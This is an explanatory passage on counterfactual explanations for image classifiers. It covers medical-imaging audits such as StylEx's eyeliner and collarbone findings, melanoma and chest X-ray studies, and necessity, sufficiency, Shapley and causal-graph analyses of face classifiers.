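The first three of the Google study's four stages were the StylEx steps of training a classifier, training a generator with it and searching for the most influential attributes. In the fourth, a panel of experts looked at pictures with each attribute increased or decreased, described the change and suggested why the attribute might help the classifier.

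The table gives one attribute for each prediction. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Prediction | Image | AUC | A change that raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Front of the eye | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens |
| High blood sugar | Front of the eye | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin |
| Low haemoglobin | Front of the eye | 0.79 | Thicker eyeliner |
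| Smoker | Retina | 0.71 | Wider veins |
| High blood pressure | Retina | 0.78 | Narrower small arteries |
| Male | Retina | 0.94 | More visible vessels behind the retina |
| Abnormal X-ray | Chest | 0.97 | Enlarged left ventricle |
| Black | Chest | 0.96 | Lower collarbones |

Some of these attributes served as positive controls, which a working method ought to find. Spokes running from the edge of the lens towards its centre are the hallmark of one type of cataract. Smoking widens the retinal veins, and heart failure can enlarge the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The search had no labels for spokes, veins or heart size, so finding them is good evidence that it can detect medically meaningful factors. This evidence does not show how many other factors the search missed. The experts also saw some changes they could not clearly describe or explain.

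Lang and colleagues aimed for classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, but those for smoking and high blood sugar reached only about 0.7. The attributes for these two predictions therefore show what fairly weak classifiers relied on, and better classifiers might rely on something else.

Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI*, describe how the nine-person panel worked. It included a chest radiologist, an ophthalmologist, a researcher who had studied how clinics use medical devices, two social scientists and the AI researchers. The doctors and AI researchers first agreed on a plain description of each change, such as "eyelid margins become paler", and considered medical explanations. The other specialists then looked for evidence for and against these explanations and asked how the data had been collected. Finally,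 the whole panel discussed why the attribute might help the classifier and agreed on a summary.

The panel included social scientists because a doctor may give a biological explanation when the real one is social. Bennett and colleagues warn that medicine has a history of presenting the effects of injustice as facts of nature. The panel therefore looked for confounding, which occurs when a third variable influences two others and makes them appear directly related. According to Lang and Cole-Lewis's 2024 summary for Google, the panel sorted associations into four categories: known, known but in need of statistical examination, novel, and probably confounded.

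### Eyeliner and haemoglobin

The classifier gave the probability that haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was below 11 grams per decilitre. This probability rose when StylEx made the eyeliner on the upper lid thicker and denser. It also rose when the blood vessels in the membrane over the white of the eye were less prominent, which doctors know as a sign of low haemoglobin.

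The doctors first suggested that menstruation linked eyeliner to anaemia, because it is associated with anaemia and people who menstruate may be more likely to wear eye makeup. The researchers had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and its output for "female" rose with the same eyeliner attribute. The panel concluded that the classifier had probably picked up confounding by sex, and possibly by age.

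For example, in a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half the women and none of the men wear eyeliner, and eyeliner has no effect on anyone's blood.

| Group | Patients | With low haemoglobin | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with eyeliner | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Women without eyeliner | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Men | 400 | 12 | 3% |

Of the 700 people without eyeliner, 42 (6%) have low haemoglobin, compared with 10% of those who wear it. A classifier that cannot reliably determine a patient's sex from a close-up of an eye will therefore predict low haemoglobin better if it uses eyeliner. But among women alone, eyeliner is unrelated to haemoglobin.

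Bennett and colleagues therefore ask whether the association would still appear in a real dataset of only female patients, or only people with darker skin. About 65% of the patients whose eyes were photographed were Hispanic and 9% were Black, so the result may not hold in other populations.

Removing eyeliner may lower the classifier's estimate of a patient's anaemia risk without changing her haemoglobin, so the classifier could miss anaemia if she has it. Lang and colleagues therefore say that developers would have to deal with the confounding before considering such a classifier for use. One remedy is to photograph everyone without makeup, though patients may not want to remove it when they later use the system.

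The results do not show how often eyeliner would change a decision. The search counted every image whose score moved by more than 0.15, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.30 counted even though it would not change a decision made at a threshold of 0.5.

### Collarbones and the patient's position

Radiologists cannot see a patient's race in a chest X-ray, but neural networks can predict it accurately. In the Google study, one attribute that influenced the race classifier was the height of the collarbones relative to the tops of the lungs. Raising the collarbones in the image lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black.

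How high the collarbones appear in an X-ray depends partly on how the hospital takes it. Outpatients usually stand while the beam passes from back to front, which gives a posteroanterior (PA) view. For patients in bed, staff often use a portable machine whose beam passes from front to back, which gives an anteroposterior (AP) view. The collarbones appear higher in AP images.

The classifier associated high collarbones with White patients, whereas the panel had expected it to associate them with Black patients. Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates, so the panel thought they would have more AP images. But in this dataset, the ratio of White to Black patients was higher among AP images than among PA images. A classifier that had learned this pattern would associate high collarbones with White patients, which could explain the result.

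The explanation fits the result, but the panel arrived at it after seeing that result. The panel also considered curvature of the spine, which would also have predicted the wrong direction. Lang and colleagues call for investigating the dataset and the classifier further. Comparing patients within a single view would be one way to test the explanation.

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite independent earlier work in which view position contributed heavily to networks' ability to recognise race. They add that a network that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Google trained this classifier specifically to predict race, so the collarbone result cannot show whether a diagnostic classifier would treat Black and White patients differently.

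The view may also explain why exposure affected the classifier for abnormal X-rays. Portable images vary more in exposure, and they often show sicker patients. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Its results section links a higher score to darker, overexposed images, but its abstract and discussion link it to underexposure.

A thicker pale ring around the cornea lowered the predicted probability of high blood sugar. This was also surprising, because older people often have such a ring and blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that refers its sickest patients elsewhere. The panel suggested that the older patients who remained were healthier than older diabetics in general, which may explain the result.

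### Changing an output or causing a disease

Lang and Cole-Lewis write that their framework "does not establish causality". Changing an attribute with StylEx is an intervention, so it can show that eyeliner affects the classifier's output, but not that eyeliner has a causal connection with haemoglobin.

The experiment tests the first claim, although if attributes are entangled, part of the effect could come from changes to the eyelashes or the surrounding skin. The paper usually describes attributes as "correlated" with the prediction, which is more cautious than necessary when an edit changes only the intended attribute.

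The second claim concerns patients, and the experiment does not change anything about them. Nobody applies makeup to a patient and measures her blood again. To learn about the effect of eyeliner on haemoglobin from existing records, researchers would need assumptions that Lang and colleagues say do not hold in their study:

- Exchangeability: the people with and without eyeliner must be comparable in everything else that affects haemoglobin. Here they differ in sex.
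- Positivity: every kind of patient must have some chance of wearing eyeliner and some chance of not wearing it. If no men wear it, the data contain no comparison among men.
- Consistency: "wearing eyeliner" must be defined well enough that a wearer's recorded haemoglobin is what she would have had if someone had assigned her to wear it.

A cause also has to come before its effect, but a prediction model trained on photographs and blood tests doesn't have to follow that order.

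Attributes that raise a classifier's score by the same amount can be related to the disease in very different ways. Cataract spokes are part of the disease. Sex probably influences both eyeliner use and low haemoglobin. Other attributes are signs of treatment. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes earlier studies in which classifiers for a collapsed lung relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after they have found the condition. Such a classifier would be least helpful for patients whose collapsed lung has not been noticed, and these patients need it most.

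Calling a factor medically sound means that doctors have reason to expect it to accompany the disease in new patients, including those from other hospitals. The factor need not cause the disease, and a good diagnostic sign is usually an effect of it. Spokes, eyeliner and drains do not cause the conditions that the classifiers predict.

### Five melanoma classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues wanted to find out whether skin cancer classifiers rely on the signs that dermatologists use. They tested:

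- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier that used the original training data
- the 2018 version of ModelDerm, an academic classifier whose later version received approval for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps for the public
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller retrained version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition

None of the classifiers performed satisfactorily on 282 images from Stanford's clinics, the only test set known to contain none of their training images. The audit itself used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs.

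The researchers made the counterfactual images by improving an existing method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. Its generator takes a photograph and a target range for the classifier's score, such as 0.8 to 0.9. It is trained to produce a realistic image that scores within that range and to recover the original from the altered image. From each photograph, the researchers made one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. They compared these two versions with each other so that any change the generator made to every image would cancel out.

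Unlike StylEx, this method can change several attributes at once. The classifier's decision differs between the two images in every pair, but as a result of all the changes together. If one image has a darker mole and pinker skin than the other, the pair does not show whether either change alone would have changed the decision.

DeGrave and colleagues also changed which real images the discriminator compared with generated ones. In the original method, it compared images generated for a high score only with real images that had received similar scores. If those real images often contained ruler markings, for example, the generator could learn to add rulers even if the classifier ignored them. The new method used real images of every score, so training no longer rewarded the generator for copying irrelevant features. This reduces the risk, which arose with StylEx, of linking a classifier's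 output to features that accompany it but don't affect it.

Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs. After removing images with visible faults, the researchers kept 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs. With five classifiers, this gave 960 pairs. The dermatologists did not know which image the classifier had classified as malignant, or which classifier they were assessing. They first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then listed the differences. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could add new ones.

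| Factor | Effect on the classifiers | Medical assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sound |
| Irregular pigment network | Towards malignant for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Sound |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction varied | Debatable |
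| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images | Debatable |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Direction varied | Almost certainly undesirable |

Darker pigmentation was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. ModelDerm responded to it unusually, possibly because it was trained without dermoscopic images.

The debatable factors could carry some real information. Brown spots can be a sign of past sun exposure, which also raises the risk of melanoma. Hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is. But neither describes the lesion itself, and the researchers found no dermatological literature establishing either as a common diagnostic sign. Pinkness usually spread across the whole image, which suggested a difference in lighting or camera settings.

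Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers made more accurate predictions, so medically plausible behaviour did not guarantee accuracy.

### Checking the effect of colour

To check the result for pinkness, DeGrave and colleagues changed only the colour of each image, using a mathematical shift in its colour values instead of a generator. They applied the shift to all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested.

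This is the audit's strongest evidence about a single factor, but it covers only colour. The researchers had no reliable way, for example, to add or remove a pigment network without changing the rest of the lesion.

The check also shows why the dermatologists' counts cannot rank the factors by their effect on a classifier. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its dermoscopic pairs, but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose score fell by 0.17. A factor can have a high count because many images contain it or because people notice it easily. People may also miss a subtle change that has a large effect on the classifier.

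Researchers can sometimes change the patient's skin instead of the image. DeGrave describes a study that tested an approved skin cancer classifier on skin before and after marking it with the violet dye that surgeons use. The results showed that the classifier relied partly on the markings. The study used no generator, so entanglement in a latent code could not explain the result.

Darker surrounding skin was harder to interpret. It pushed every classifier towards "malignant" in the clinical photographs, and it appeared most often for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The generator may have changed lighting along with skin tone, so the images cannot show which one the classifiers responded to. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying. Sensitivity to lighting could still disadvantage people with dark skin, because camera makers have often designed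 their products to reproduce light skin well.

### Newer audits of chest X-rays

More recent work changes a single named factor and checks for unwanted effects. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used written instructions to add one disease finding to a normal chest X-ray, then looked at a classifier's scores for other findings. If the classifier responds specifically to each disease, adding a lung mass should not make it more likely to report a hernia.

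All four models failed this test to some degree. In Ark+, the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass to the images raised the score for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues suggest that the models had learned that sick patients tend to have several problems at once.

Two radiology readers had checked 800 edited images, 400 each. They judged 93% realistic, and for the six findings used in the main tests, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of images. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most other findings, and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs. Heart disease often causes such fluid, so the combination is medically reasonable, but it undermines the test because a higher score for an enlarged heart may be correct. The increases for unrelated findings such as hernia are better evidence of a fault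 in the classifier.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises the general problem that an altered image may reflect the generator's tendencies instead of the classifier's decision boundary. Its method uses no generator and builds the changes from the parts of images that the classifier relies on. These images may be less realistic, but according to the paper, realism matters less in an audit than whether the classifier puts an image close to the original in the other class.

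Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, also studied the difference between AP and PA views. They trained ten classifiers to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and made the link between view and disease stronger in each successive training set. They then changed only the view in the test images and counted how often the prediction changed.

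The rate rose from 11% for the classifier trained without the artificial link to 47% for the one trained with the strongest link. Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem, since the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Because the researchers had set the strength of the link, they could check the audit against a known answer. The experiment also tested more directly than Google's study whether changing one attribute would have changed the decision.

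The individual rates are less certain than the upward trend. In a separate test, a program that detects effusion in images recovered the original label only 72.6% of the time after the generator changed the view. Either the program made mistakes or some edits also altered the fluid. Such errors could account for part of the 11%, but they would not by themselves explain why the rate rose as the artificial link got stronger.

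View and disease are also linked in real hospitals. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026), an analysis of 112,104 chest X-rays, found more abnormality labels on AP images, but describes this as an association, not an effect of the view. One likely reason is that patients with serious disease are less able to stand. Xing and colleagues represent this in one of their causal graphs with an arrow from effusion to view. Changing the view in an image can therefore reveal a classifier's shortcut, even though lying down did not cause the effusion.

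Developers can use the altered images to repair a classifier as well as audit it. In the most biased setting, Xing and colleagues added copies of the training images with the view switched. The added copies reduced the share of predictions that changed with the view from 59.3% to 11.5%. Cooke and colleagues also retrained a classifier with edited images, which improved its AUC for five of six findings in tests on data from other hospitals. But each edited image contained only one added finding, and the retrained classifier tended to miss a second disease when one was already present.

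Others have begun to use altered images in teaching. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (2026) describes a study in which medical students and doctors compared a patient's real X-ray with a version altered to show a different disease. An image for teaching must show what the disease would do to the patient's body, whereas an image for an audit must show what the classifier responds to, even if that is something medically irrelevant, such as eyeliner.

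## Face attributes: influential, necessary and sufficient factors compared

In the Google team's medical search, an attribute counted as influential if it moved the score far enough, even when the decision stayed the same. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argued that this kind of importance can mislead, because a feature can carry a large weight without affecting the decision, or carry no weight and still reverse it. Their examples are systems such as credit scoring, where the features are already inputs. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) addressed the same problem for faces by counting changes in the decision instead of changes in score, and gave each attribute separate scores for necessity and sufficiency.

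### Weights that do not settle the decision

Each factor's weight is its Shapley value, which is its average effect on the output over every order in which the factors could be added one at a time.

In the first example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a system has three features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its score is

x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃,

and it decides "yes" if the score is at least 1. With all three features present, the score is 22. Adding x₃ raises the score by 20 if it comes last, by 10 if it comes second and by 0 if it comes first, so its Shapley value is 10. The other two features get 6 each. By this measure x₃ is the most important feature, yet it can never affect the decision. It adds to the score only when x₁ or x₂ is present, and either of those is enough for a "yes".

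An obvious remedy is to compute Shapley values for the decision itself, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The weight of x₃ then drops to 0, as it should. But three quite different systems turn out to have the same weights:

| Score | Weights of x₁, x₂, x₃ for the decision | What flips the "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing x₁ and x₂ together |
| x₁x₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing x₁ or x₂ |
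| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + 3x₁x₂x₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing x₁, x₂ or x₃ |

In the last system, removing x₃ lowers the score from 1 to 0 and flips the decision, although x₃ has a weight of zero. The weight is zero because adding x₃ turns "no" into "yes" in two of the six orders and "yes" into "no" in two others, and these changes cancel out when averaged.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a set of inputs for which changing all of them changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not. The second condition makes the set irreducible, which excludes inputs that contribute nothing to the change in the decision. A decision can have several such explanations, and the right-hand column of the table lists them for each system. "Changing" an input means replacing it with a value chosen for the application, such as the average.

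They also simulated a lender, using real data from the loan platform Lending Club. The lender refused anyone whose estimated chance of default was above 23%. One refused applicant would have got the loan with either an average loan amount or an average income. When the analysis covered only these two features, each had a weight of 0.5. With a threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed both changes, but the weights would still have been 0.5 each. An applicant deciding what to do next needs to know whether one change is enough or she needs both, and she can't learn this from the weights.

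Finding every irreducible set can take too long, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper's search starts with the changes that lower the score most, much like Subset selection in StylEx. But once it finds a set that flips the decision, it also tests that set's smaller subsets, so it can drop unnecessary changes.

### Moving a face towards chosen attributes

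Alipour and colleagues studied a classifier that labels faces "attractive" or "not attractive". It was trained on CelebA, whose attractiveness labels are the annotators' opinions, so the study is about what the classifier learned from those opinions. They tested six other CelebA attributes: blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, a moustache, being young and being male.

Denton and colleagues had moved every face along the same latent direction for a given attribute. The 2022 method instead uses a shift predictor, a small neural network M that works out a separate move for each face. Its inputs are a StyleGAN2 code z and a request for each attribute: +1 to increase it, −1 to decrease it or 0 to leave it unset. Its output is a new code ẑ. Training repeats four steps:

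1. Draw random codes and random requests.
2. Let M compute the new codes.
3. Generate the new faces and run an attribute classifier on them. This is a separate network that estimates CelebA attributes from an image.
4. Adjust M to reduce the loss L = L_a + γ‖ẑ − z‖.

The first term, L_a, is large when the attribute classifier's estimates don't match the requests. Attributes whose request is 0 don't contribute to it. The second term grows with the distance between the old and new codes, so it keeps the new face similar to the original, and γ sets its weight. Nobody has to label the generated faces, and the generator can be trained on a different dataset than the classifier.

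### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

Write a for an attribute that is present and â for one that is absent, y for a positive decision and ŷ for a negative one. The scores are

NEC = P(ŷ after setting A to â | a, y),

SUF = P(y after setting A to a | â, ŷ).

An attribute's necessity (NEC) is the probability that removing it would reverse the decision for a face that has the attribute and received the positive decision. Its sufficiency (SUF) is the probability that adding it would reverse the decision for a face that lacks the attribute and received the negative decision. If a classifier labels 80 faces with makeup as attractive and removing the makeup flips 20 of those decisions, NEC is 0.25. If it labels 120 faces without makeup as unattractive and adding makeup flips 60, SUF is 0.5.

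In their experiments, Alipour and colleagues increased or decreased each attribute from the value a face already had. This gives each attribute four scores. For example, NEC⁺ for baldness is the share of "attractive" faces that lose the label when they become balder, so a high score means that not getting balder is necessary for keeping the label. Denton and colleagues, who counted flips in each direction separately, also measured flip rates among faces that started with a given decision.

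The researchers generated 200 random faces. These attributes had the highest scores:

| Edit | Attractive to not attractive (NEC) | Not attractive to attractive (SUF) |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | Baldness, moustache, maleness | Heavy makeup, blond hair, youngness |
| Decrease | Youngness, heavy makeup, blond hair | Maleness, baldness |

The researchers also checked the method on a model whose workings they knew, a logistic regression that predicts attractiveness from the attribute classifier's outputs. Maleness, moustache and baldness had negative coefficients in this model, and increasing them had high necessity scores. Youngness and heavy makeup had large positive coefficients, and increasing them had the highest sufficiency scores. This agreement is encouraging, but the regression's only inputs come from an attribute classifier like the one that guided M's training, so the check could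 not detect whether M had changed that classifier's output by altering something other than the makeup.

### Dividing a change in score among attributes

*Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* (Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper from the same group, combines the shift predictor with Shapley values. It divides up the difference in prediction between a face and a counterfactual image of that face. An ordinary Shapley analysis compares a prediction with the prediction for an average input, but an average face may not be a sensible image. Here, every intermediate image is also a complete face, because M can change any subset of the attributes and leave the rest unset. Five attributes give 32 combinations.

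Increasing baldness and maleness in one face, and decreasing youngness, makeup and blond hair, lowered its attractiveness score from 0.73 to 0.12. The change in baldness contributed 0.34 to the fall, youngness 0.28, blond hair 0.03 and makeup 0.02, while the increase in maleness raised the score by 0.07.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, so that a fall of more than 0.23 flips the decision. Baldness has a Shapley value of 0.34, but changing baldness alone might not flip the decision for this face. The value is an average over the orders in which the factors are changed, and changing baldness might lower the score by only 0.1 in a young face and by far more in an old one. One of the 32 combinations changes only baldness, so running the classifier on that image would show whether the decision flips.

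A later study of CelebA classifiers shows that a concept can rank high yet flip few decisions. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) compares the probability of sufficiency with TCAV, an established method for ranking concepts. TCAV finds a direction for a concept inside the network and measures the share of images whose score would rise with a tiny step in that direction. For women whom the classifier had labelled not attractive, arched eyebrows had the highest TCAV score, 0.995, but giving young women in this group arched eyebrows flipped only 3.4% of the decisions. Making a big nose smaller had a lower TCAV score, 0.745, and flipped 57.4%.

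Part of the gap could arise because TCAV counts any rise in the score, however small. Another possible reason, suggested by Bjøru and colleagues, is that the TCAV direction comes from photographs in which arched eyebrows appear with other attributes, whereas their generated images were meant to change only the eyebrows.

### When two factors are each enough

For leaf A in the opening section, removing either the spots or the yellowing does not change the decision, but removing both does. Neither factor is therefore necessary alone, but the pair is, and it is the leaf's only irreducible explanation. Each factor is also sufficient when the other is absent, since restoring either one after both are removed makes the classifier call the leaf sick again.

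This is overdetermination, in which several factors are present and each would have been enough. It matches the first row of the earlier table, where x₁ is spots, x₂ is yellowing and x₃ is size. Leaf B, with no spots and slight yellowing, matches the second row because it counts as sick only with both its yellowing and its size. In each leaf, the two factors that matter each have a Shapley value of 0.5 for the decision, although a single change flips the decision for leaf B and no single change flips it for leaf A.

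In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure called responsibility, which distinguishes the two leaves. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues describe it in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) as 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other factors that have to change before the decision depends on this one. Yellowing has a responsibility of 1 in leaf B but 1/2 in leaf A, where the spots have to be removed before the decision depends on yellowing.

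Removing the spots from leaf A would not change the invented classifier's decision, nor that of a classifier that ignores spots completely. An auditor who tests only this can't distinguish the two classifiers, but can do so with the sufficiency score (SUF). Spots have a SUF of 1 for the invented classifier, because adding full spots to any healthy leaf without them makes it classify the leaf as sick, and a SUF of 0 for the classifier that ignores them.

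### "Even if" and "because"

Darwiche and Hirth (2020) give a more informative form for such answers in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. They treat a classifier as a logical rule over features that are present or absent. A sufficient reason for a decision is a minimal set of the case's own features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. A feature is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason.

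They allow the statement "the decision was made because of these features" only when there is a single sufficient reason. If we treat each factor as fully present or absent, leaf A has two sufficient reasons, spots and yellowing, so "sick because of its spots" is wrong by their definition. Without the spots, yellowing is the only sufficient reason left, so it is correct to say that the leaf would count as sick even if it had no spots, because it is yellow. From this statement we can still answer "no" to the flip question, and we also learn which factor keeps the leaf classified as sick.

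The distinction matters most for factors that ought to play no part. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits applicants who have good grades and either passed an entrance exam, are male or come from a rich town. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. She would also have been admitted if she came from a poor town, so this decision is unbiased. But good grades and a rich town are also a sufficient reason for admitting her. Among women with good grades who failed the exam, the college admits only those from a rich town. Darwiche and Hirth prove that, in general, if a protected feature appears in any sufficient reason for any decision, the classifier makes a biased decision on some possible applicant.

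If shortening the hair in one image does not change a smile detector's decision, that is weak evidence that the detector ignores hair, because a broad smile may have been enough by itself. An auditor would have to repeat the edit on faces with more ambiguous expressions.

Overdetermination seems to be common in photographs. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divided each of 5,000 pictures into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. About 30% of the pictures had more than one such set, with at most one patch in common. This suggests that a classifier can often reach the same decision from different parts of a picture, although the search tested patches rather than factors. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) presents a method that reports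 these cases directly, by comparing a picture with a GAN-generated contrast image and listing the regions that are each sufficient for the decision.

Darwiche and Hirth's guarantee covers every possible value of the remaining features, which is hard to establish for an image classifier. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) also uses a weaker definition. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier gives the original class when everything else is masked. In one example, a small set of pixels was sufficient for "ladybug", but uncovering a few more pixels of the same photograph changed the classification to a young newt. Likewise, a SUF score for makeup describes the faces that the researchers edited, with their other attributes as they were, and may not hold if those attributes change even slightly.

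### A factor that never came into play

A similar pattern of flips can arise when only one of the two factors affected the decision. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine a bank that checks the credit of men and refuses women outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused because she is a woman. Changing only her gender would not get her the loan, because the bank would then check her credit and refuse her for that, and changing only her credit would not help either. She would get the loan only if both changed, just as leaf A becomes healthy only when both of its factors change.

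But the bank never looked at Alice's credit, so it seems wrong to blame her credit for the refusal. Philosophers call it preemption when one factor prevents another from having any effect. Urbaniak and colleagues identify her gender as the cause by holding fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, then changing her gender. In that imagined case, the bank grants the loan. Necessity and sufficiency scores do not include this step, and they give her credit a share of the responsibility comparable to her gender's.

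The test requires access to the network's computation between input and decision. Researchers who alter a face and see only the final score can discover that each of two attributes is enough for the decision when the other is absent, but not whether the network used both for this face.

### The population behind the scores

NEC and SUF are averages over a group of images, so they can change while the classifier stays the same. Suppose a collection has 100 full-sized leaves with full spots, all classified as sick. If 70 of them are also fully yellow, removing the spots changes the decision for only the other 30, so the NEC of spots is 0.30. If only 10 are fully yellow, it is 0.90. The classifier gives spots the same weight in both cases, but in the second, fewer leaves are yellow enough to be classified as sick without spots.

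Bjøru and colleagues found a large difference between men and women in a classifier of young and old faces. Giving people grey hair flipped the decision from "young" to "old" for 31.8% of 1,505 faces, but the rate was 58.0% for men and 18.1% for women. About two-thirds of the faces were women's, and with equal numbers of each the overall rate would have been about 38%. A single global score would therefore understate how often grey hair changes the decision for men.

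Alipour and colleagues computed their scores on random StyleGAN2 faces, whose mix of ages and hairstyles may differ from that of the people the classifier might be used on. They also used only 200 faces. If 100 of them started out as "attractive", a NEC of 0.30 would have a margin of error of about 0.09, so attributes with similar scores could easily be in the wrong order.

### The attribute classifier behind the edits

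The scores depend just as much on the attribute classifier used to evaluate the edits during training. The shift predictor can achieve a low loss with any edit that makes this classifier give the requested output. If the classifier associates long hair with makeup, a request for makeup may lengthen the hair. The loss does not directly penalise changes to the unset attributes, so only the limit on the distance between codes restrains them. Balakrishnan and colleagues had paid people to rate every generated face, so they could detect and adjust for such changes.

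Other attributes changed along with the intended one. Alipour and colleagues present this partly as a strength, because the altered faces follow the combinations found in realistic images. But it is a weakness for the flip question. Bald people are more often older men, so a face that moves towards typical bald faces may also become older and more masculine, and the NEC⁺ score for baldness would then include all three effects. The researchers had assumed that the six attributes were independent, and they name the failure to separate their effects as a drawback of the method.

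Bjøru and colleagues identify a related fault in their own generator, which represents age only as young or old. When they changed another attribute and kept the age label at "young", the generator could make a very young face older and a nearly old face younger. If the face was close to the decision threshold, this small shift in age could flip the decision, and the explanation would wrongly present the other attribute as the cause. As with reconstructions, comparing the edited face with one generated from unchanged labels should remove much of this error.

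## Faces with a causal graph: should a factor's effects change with it?

Alipour and colleagues treated their six attributes as independent, although age can make a person bald. A causal graph can record such effects as arrows between factors, for example from age to grey hair. The question "Would changing this person's age have changed the decision?" can then refer to an isolated change, which alters the person's age and holds every other factor fixed, or to a propagated change, which also lets age affect the other factors, so the hair may turn grey.

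### Two ways to make a face older

An invented classifier shows the difference. It gives each face the score

sigmoid(3 − 2 × age − 2 × grey hair),

where age is 0 for a young face and 1 for an old one, and grey hair is 0 if absent and 1 if present. The decision is "yes" when the score is at least 0.5.

| Face | Sum inside the sigmoid | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, dark hair | 3 | 0.95 | yes |
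| Old, dark hair | 1 | 0.73 | yes |
| Old, grey hair | −1 | 0.27 | no |
| Young, grey hair | 1 | 0.73 | yes |

For the young, dark-haired face, changing only the age lowers the score to 0.73 and the decision stays the same. If the hair turns grey as well, the score falls to 0.27 and the decision flips. The causal arrow runs from age to hair colour, so dyeing the hair grey doesn't change the age. Changing this person's hair therefore gives 0.73 whether or not the factor's effects change with it.

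Isolated changes show what the classifier responds to, which a developer needs to know to repair it. Another classifier might compute its score as sigmoid(3 − 4 × grey hair), which ignores age. A propagated change of age gives both classifiers a score of 0.27. An isolated change distinguishes them because it leaves the second classifier's score at 0.95.

Someone who asks how the system would treat her at 70 needs the propagated change, in which the effects of age change too. The second classifier ignores age itself, but she would still get a "no" if her hair had turned grey.

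The effect of changing one factor in isolation also depends on which factors the graph lists. A photograph shows age only through its effects, such as grey hair and wrinkles. If the graph lists grey hair but not wrinkles, making a face older "with everything else fixed" still adds wrinkles. If it lists both, the wrinkles are held fixed too, so the face changes less.

### From a graph to altered faces

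Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, proposed a method for propagated changes. Their motivating example is a classifier that estimates gender from a face, with hair colour, age, makeup and facial hair as possible factors. The method requires a known causal graph and the value of every factor in the training images. It has five steps:

1. Learn the effects. Each factor gets a small neural network that takes the values of its direct causes and returns a probability distribution, such as a 40% chance of grey hair for an old person.
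2. Intervene. Set the chosen factor to its new value and delete the arrows leading into it. If gender affects facial hair, adding a beard deletes that arrow and leaves gender alone.
3. Sample. Draw new values for every factor that the changed one affects, directly or indirectly. All other factors keep their values.
4. Generate. Produce an altered image from the original photograph and each new set of values.
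5. Average. Run the classifier on the altered images and average its predictions, if desired giving more weight to likelier sets of values or to those closest to the original.

The average score can hide flips. If our young face has a 40% chance of grey hair after ageing, its average score is 0.4 × 0.27 + 0.6 × 0.73 ≈ 0.55, which is above the threshold even though 40% of the altered faces get a "no". Parafita and Vitrià also allow averaging the decisions themselves, which would show the 40%.

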